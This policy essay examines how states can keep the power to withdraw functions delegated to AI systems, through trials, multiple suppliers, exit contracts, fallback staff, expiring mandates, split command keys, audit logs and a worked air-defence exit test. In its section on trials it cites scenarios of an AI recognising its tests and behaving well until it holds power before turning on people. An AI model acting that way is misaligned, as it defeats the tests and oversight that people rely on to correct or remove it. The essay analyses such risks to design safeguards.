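The state could instead begin with a trial that costs 5, reveals how the system behaves and allows the state to withdraw. It would keep a good system and drop a bad one:

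0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 5 = 65

The trial is worth 55 more than the immediate grant, so binding at once makes sense only if it brings more than 55 in extra benefit. A rival might, for example, disarm only if the state cannot revoke the grant, but an advocate of binding would have to explain where such a large benefit comes from.

### When a trial reveals too little

The calculation assumes that a bad system behaves badly during the trial. A capable one might behave well until it holds real power. Suppose that a certain share of bad systems pass the trial, after which the state makes the grant permanent:

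| Bad systems that pass the trial | Value of holding a trial first |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| 50% | 35 |
| 90% | 11 |
| All | 5 |

An immediate grant is worth 10, so even a poor trial is worth holding unless more than about 92% of bad systems would pass it. But that many may pass. In AI 2027, a disloyal AI recognises its tests because they are shorter and simpler than its normal work. Consensus-1 later waits unusually long before turning on people, so most of them believe it is safe. The Turkish guard that served al-Mu'tasim also gave little sign that its officers would murder a later caliph.

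A state would have to give an enforcer real power to find out how it behaves with it, and might then be unable to take that power back. A longer trial would not solve this problem if the system remained too weak to resist. The state could learn more from better methods of examining the system's internal computations, but researchers would have to develop them first.

A supporter of binding can reply that option value depends on learning, so delay brings little benefit if no trial can reveal whether the system is good. Meanwhile, a rival gets closer to having its weapon every month. This is correct, but the same ignorance undermines the case for making the grant at all. The grant is worth making only if the chance of a good system is above two-thirds. Its expected value is 10 at a probability of 0.7 but −5 at 0.65, and nobody could tell these probabilities apart for a system nobody had seen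 in power.

### Would a revocable enforcer deter anyone?

The best argument for irrevocability is that an enforcer may be useless if its owner can call it off. A rival could attack or cheat, then threaten something worse unless the owner called off the enforcer. The owner might well agree, since retaliation would come too late to prevent the attack or the cheating.

However, retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. Suppose a rival would gain 50 from an attack if the owner called off the enforcer, and lose 100 if the enforcer retaliated. Attacking is worthwhile only if the rival thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the owner will call off the enforcer. A revocable enforcer could therefore prevent many attacks, particularly if calling it off required several officials and took several days.

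A much larger gain changes the result. A state that expected to gain 1,000, perhaps by permanently dominating its rivals, would attack if it saw more than a 9% chance that the enforcer would stand down. Winning a race to build superintelligence might bring a gain that large, so the case for irrevocability is strongest where a mistake in the enforcer's design would also do the most damage.

### Errors that nobody can correct

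An irrevocable enforcer preserves its makers' errors along with their intentions, particularly if copying keeps its goals from changing. A treaty written in 2028 might define a forbidden weapon in terms that also cover a medical device invented in 2040. Ordinary governments would amend the definition or ignore it. An enforcer built to put the treaty above later orders would shut down the hospitals that used the device, unless its makers had foreseen the problem or allowed for amendments.

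But a government that can correct errors in these systems can also remove their safeguards. A government that wants to shoot protesters is the one most likely to cancel a ban on drones firing at unarmed crowds. This is a good reason to make a few narrow prohibitions very hard to change. If drones can never fire on a crowd, the government still has other ways to keep order, so a mistake in the rule would usually do less harm than a mistake by an AI enforcer with power over the whole state.

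Binding future governments can help secure an agreement, but it may harm people outside that agreement. The US Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause before the same year. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia had warned that their states would not join without such protection, so the clause may have helped to create the union. The people whom traders enslaved and shipped to America in those years had no say in the agreement. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. If the clause had had no expiry date and an AI system had enforced it, no later Congress could have ended the trade.

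## How the power to withdraw can be kept

A state that wants to be able to withdraw functions from AI systems has to prepare while those systems still work well. What it should prepare depends on what it may want to take back. A second supplier can protect it against a price rise, but if its courts forbid machines to decide who enters the country, it will need trained officers. Keeping those officers in reserve is an expensive way to guard against a price rise alone.

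### Several suppliers

The Pentagon now wants several AI models on its classified networks. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations with Anthropic, argues that the leading model changes every month or even every week, so a military with only one may fall behind, Vincent reports. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in April that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", according to Business Today's *US military expands Google AI partnership for classified work*.

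The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 are supposed to put this into practice. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and reports that the Pentagon wants an architecture that prevents lock-in. But the eight companies cannot all replace one another, because they supply different layers of one system, according to *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary that favours the change. OpenAI and Google provide leading models, Nvidia the computing hardware and SpaceX the connectivity. If SpaceX's service were limited, as it was over Ukraine, none of the companies that supply models could replace it. A ministry should therefore count its alternatives for each layer separately.

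The commentary acknowledges that using several suppliers makes integration harder and coordination more complex. Staff also have to certify and learn each model, including those they rarely use. The number of suppliers may also shrink over time. Toh and Mullins recall that, from the late 1970s, the US government gave up much of its own capacity to produce weapons and maintain systems because it expected commercial competition to lower costs. After the Cold War, the defence industry merged into a handful of dominant firms, and costs did not fall.

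Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain parts of its AI infrastructure, above all the data systems that feed the models. A military that owned its data platform could change the models connected to it without asking Palantir. They accept that this would be inefficient and very expensive at first, and they do not propose to stop buying commercial technology.

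### Contracts that plan for the end

European banks already have to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers suppliers of digital services such as cloud computing. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a bank must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and weigh the costs and benefits of using several. It must also keep an exit plan, test it and review it periodically. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves to another company or takes the work back.

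A defence ministry could copy most of this. The transition period matters most, because the contract would give the ministry one in advance, whereas the Pentagon obtained one from Anthropic amid threats and the Afghan air force never had one. A transition period would be much less useful if the supplier were foreign and its government had ordered it to stop.

Figures from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, suggest that banks often find it hard to leave outside suppliers. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so banks had no easy way out for about 78% of their critical outsourced functions. The data are from the end of 2023, before DORA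 applied, so they show the problem the law is meant to solve but not whether it has worked.

In the United States, the House and Senate defence policy bills for 2027 would strengthen the military's negotiating position. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), both would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights let an agency use a contractor's technical data and share it with other contractors, but only for government work. The Senate's version is narrower and does not settle how the rights would apply to subcontractors. Since AI systems often combine several companies' products, an agency could end up with rights to the platform but not to the model inside it.

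Suppliers will charge for such terms. In the earlier example, a police force overpaid its supplier because moving its cameras to a rival would have cost £6 million. If better exit terms cut that cost to £2 million, they would save the force up to £4 million at the next renewal. The force should therefore be willing to pay something for these terms at the start, even though a bid without them would look cheaper.

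### People who can still do the work

A return to human operation requires fallback capacity, which contracts cannot supply. The US Navy let one fallback skill lapse and later revived it: celestial navigation, or finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant. In *Charting a New Course*, an article by the US Naval Academy's press office, Arneson (2015) says that the university programme that trains many naval officers stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Academy in 2006. The Los Angeles Times (2015) dates the Academy's decision to the late 1990s. The dates may differ because the Academy dropped the full course first and the remaining lessons later.

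The Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in the summer of 2015, on the orders of the head of the Navy. Officers worried that hackers or jamming could disable satellite navigation, and Arneson notes that an electrical fault could do the same. Third-year students got only three hours of lessons within an existing navigation course, with homework and tests, and nearly 600 students a year practised on summer cruises.

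Three hours of lessons are not enough to train a navigator, and nobody has published a test of whether these officers could cross an ocean without satellites. A naval officer quoted in KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* estimated that a skilled user can fix a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, compared with a few feet by satellite. That is accurate enough in mid-ocean but useless for entering a harbour in fog. A fallback can be less accurate than the system it replaces, as long as it keeps the ship safe until the crew can repair that system or reach port.

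The Navy could revive the skill after nine years or more because textbooks still described it and sailors in ocean races still practised it. A border service would find it harder to recover the ability to question a nervous traveller, because officers mostly learn this from other officers.

People who know the manual method also need equipment and regular practice. Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* describes a 1997 exercise that exposed serious weaknesses in the Pentagon's computer security. A Navy captain who knew the results planned to begin his next command by having his cruiser's crew practice manual procedures. The same drill would be impossible on a patrol boat without a bridge.

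Some fallback capacity is cheap compared with the system it protects. The hypothetical border service has 500 interviewers and would need about 670 officers to work every gate at the old standard. It could hire 170 more and have all 670 take turns at manual gates. At £50,000 each, the extra salaries would come to £8.5 million a year, or about 14 pence for each of its 60 million crossings. In an emergency nobody would be left to conduct interviews, so this plan could cover a few bad weeks or months but would not be a permanent alternative.

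### Authority that runs out

A legislature can also set a date on which a delegation ends unless legislators vote to renew it. Those who want to keep the system must then persuade the legislature to do so, and a new government has a regular opportunity to stop it.

Laws made armies depend on the consent of legislatures long before AI. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. In practice, Congress funds it yearly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill, would provide money only for the year ending 30 September 2027.

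That draft is dated 15 November 2026, more than six weeks after the financial year began. Congress often covers such delays with temporary funding at roughly the previous level, so existing programmes continue. A time limit therefore protects the power to withdraw only if the system stops when the legislature does nothing.

Votes on the whole defence budget also make it hard to reject a single AI system. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House approved its $1.15 trillion policy bill by 219 votes to 206 in July, while Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill over the Iran war and the level of spending. A member who objected only to one AI system would have had to vote against soldiers' pay as well. A separate vote on each major delegation would avoid this but take up a lot of a legislature's time.

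Expiry dates may be much better at removing powers that agencies no longer want than powers they still want, as American surveillance law suggests. In March 2020 Congress allowed a power to collect business records in security investigations to lapse. The National Security Agency had already shut down the phone-records programme that relied on that power, having found the programme of little value. But Congress renewed the power to collect foreigners' messages from American companies in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with some added restrictions, because the agencies called it indispensable.

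Rules that a ministry sets for itself are weaker still. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which a defence secretary can change without Congress. Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected it to change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He had good reasons, including new threats and lessons from Iran, but a rule that a ministry can rewrite whenever circumstances change does not preserve anyone else's power to stop the ministry. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends that Congress write limits into the 2027 defence bill instead.

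Courts can stop a system between votes, as they did with SyRI, if the law lets people sue without first proving personal harm. A judge might halt something the country needs, but a court can reduce that risk by setting a deadline instead of ordering an immediate stop, as Germany's constitutional court did for Hesse.

### Dividing command

None of these measures helps if whoever commands the AI force ignores contracts, votes and court rulings. Rulers have long tried to prevent this by dividing their armed forces, so that a presidential guard or militia can resist the army.

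De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested this method, known as counterbalancing, using 16 case studies and data on many countries' security forces. Coups against rulers who divided their forces were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she adds that divided forces can fight less well and that dividing them makes a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, likewise found that efforts to prevent coups generally increased the risk of civil war.

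The direction of causation is uncertain. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they are already in danger of a coup.

Two AI forces would resist each other's commanders only if they had separate software, separate signing keys and people in charge who wanted different things. If one company could update both, it could make them obey the same commander. Dividing the keys to a single force may be simpler. Suppose that five institutions, such as the presidency, the defence ministry, the legislature, the supreme court and an inspectorate, each hold a key, and that a plotter has an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each. If the president's key alone can send the force into a city, the plotter has a 10% chance of being able to send it. If the order needs any three of the five keys, his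 chance falls to about 0.9%. It would be much higher if the president had appointed the heads of the other four institutions.

Collecting three signatures takes too long when a missile is minutes away, so a state could require them only for operations inside its own borders and for software updates. Updates are included because one could remove the requirement. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists both this kind of divided command and geofencing (software limits on where a machine may operate).

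Someone still has to decide what an ambiguous rule means. In its earlier work on coups, Forethought considers training AI systems to defer to a committee that interprets the rules, but warns that the committee could then stage a coup itself. A supreme court has no such power today, because soldiers would probably ignore it if it claimed to run the country.

### Overseeing secret systems

A legislature cannot withdraw a system it does not know about, and military AI is mostly secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to get. The companies would struggle to act as watchdogs because, as Forethought points out, government contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how officials use their models.

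Forethought wants Congress to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to give them the legal status of federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that reviews foreign-intelligence surveillance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security, and whistleblowers in secret agencies would find it easier to speak to members of Congress. For any large government-run AI project, Forethought suggests a plan drawn up in advance, with a board of several institutions, compulsory outside audits and an expiry date.

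It also recommends that lawmakers and judges use AI themselves, because people reading logs by hand could not keep up with thousands of systems. It argues that AI systems may be easier to audit than officials, since they reason in text and leave records automatically. This holds only if the logs are complete and the reasoning in them reflects what the system is doing. A ministry that stored its own logs could also delete any that reflected badly on it, so the auditor would need a copy that the ministry could not alter.

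Forethought thinks much of this is achievable because Congress must pass defence and intelligence bills every year and can attach provisions to them. The House's 2027 defence bill already includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. Forethought is less confident about outside pressure from journalists and campaigners, who would have the hardest time with the classified uses that matter most.

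### Where these measures fall short

A state can follow good rules on suppliers and still lose its human skills. DORA allows the same loss in banks, because a bank may plan either to move a service to another provider or to take it in-house, and does not have to plan for both. A law for security functions could require both plans for any that the state could not survive losing.

Having several suppliers also protects less well against faults than against price rises, since models trained in similar ways may fail together. The Pentagon's policy could make this worse, because if the Pentagon always buys frontier models, it will tend to choose the ones whose errors are most alike. It could keep one slower or older system of a different design, but users would probably complain about it.

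Practice is easy to cut because nothing bad happens in the year an agency cuts it. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute on teaching seamanship notes the "tremendous pressure" on trainers to add new subjects, and every new subject takes hours from an old one. The Navy responded by making celestial navigation a requirement in its manual of officers' core skills. That helps, although a later admiral could remove the requirement. A legislature could go further by refusing to renew an AI contract until the agency passes a test without using the system.

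Measures that preserve the power to withdraw may help a rival. Money spent on reserve officers and manual radios can't be spent on drones, and an army that pauses for drills and signatures gives its enemy a chance to attack. Forethought concedes that its rules could slow adoption and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. It therefore favours safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

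The strength an army gives up to keep fallback capacity has to be weighed against the protection it provides if the AI fails. Suppose the fallback reduces the army's normal strength from 100 to 97. If an enemy disables the AI, the army has a strength of 60 with the fallback and 20 without it. The fallback then raises the army's expected strength if the chance of losing the AI in a war is above about 7%, the point at which the expected loss (3 × 0.93) roughly equals the expected gain (40 × 0.07). Having no fallback also raises that chance, because the enemy has more to gain by attacking the AI. For functions where losing the AI would do less damage, or where a manual method would achieve almost nothing, the advantage given to a rival that keeps no fallback could outweigh the protection.

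### An exit test for air-defence alerts

A government can find out whether its fallback works by switching the AI system off. Take a hypothetical country where an AI-operated system combines radar and other sensor data, decides which objects are threats, and sends warnings to sirens, phones and missile batteries. The country is at peace and divides its airspace into six regions. An inspectorate independent of both the ministry and the supplier could run the test as follows:

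1. It picks one region by lot and gives a day's notice, so that the ministry cannot fill the control room with its best people. If the ministry postpones the test without proof of a real threat, that counts as a failure.
2. It switches off the AI's classifications and automatic warnings, the supplier's remote support, and any AI that cleans up the radar picture. The radars, sirens and telephones stay on, and human operators decide when to sound the alarm.
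3. The AI keeps running on a separate screen that only an inspector can see. If a real attack appears, the inspector restores it at once.
4. The test lasts 14 days, long enough to include night shifts, weekends, illness and fatigue.
5. Real attacks are rare in peacetime, so the inspectors insert 200 simulated threats into the radar data, along with harmless aircraft and flocks of birds. Simulated alarms go to a recorder instead of the sirens.

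The ministry and the inspectorate agree the pass marks beforehand. If people need three minutes to reach a shelter, a later warning counts as a miss. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threats with at least three minutes' warning | 95% | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| False alarms in 14 days | No more than 4 | 3 |
| Fall in detection between the first and last four days | No more than 5 points | 3 points |
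| Qualified operators in the whole country | 240, or 40 per region | 150 |

A region fails the test if it fails any one measure, and this region failed two. The missed threats are unlikely to be due to bad luck, because with 200 trials the margin of error around 88% is about 4.5 points either way. The shortage of operators would be a failure even if the crew had caught every threat, because one well-staffed region does not show that the country could run all six.

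The detailed results are more useful than the overall verdict. Suppose the operators gave timely warning of 127 of the 130 missiles but only 49 of the 70 low-flying drones. The country could take back missile alerts wherever it had enough staff, but not drone alerts. If it can train 30 operators a year and nobody leaves, it needs three years to fill the 90 missing posts, and it could use that time to practise warning of drones.

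A failure would be a reason to forbid the ministry to close more manual posts or extend the system to new tasks until it passed. It would not be a reason to switch the AI off for good, because that would leave people without warnings. A country under daily attack could not responsibly run the test on live defences, but it could replay recorded raids to operators in a simulator. This would test the operators' skill but not whether the manual telephones still worked.
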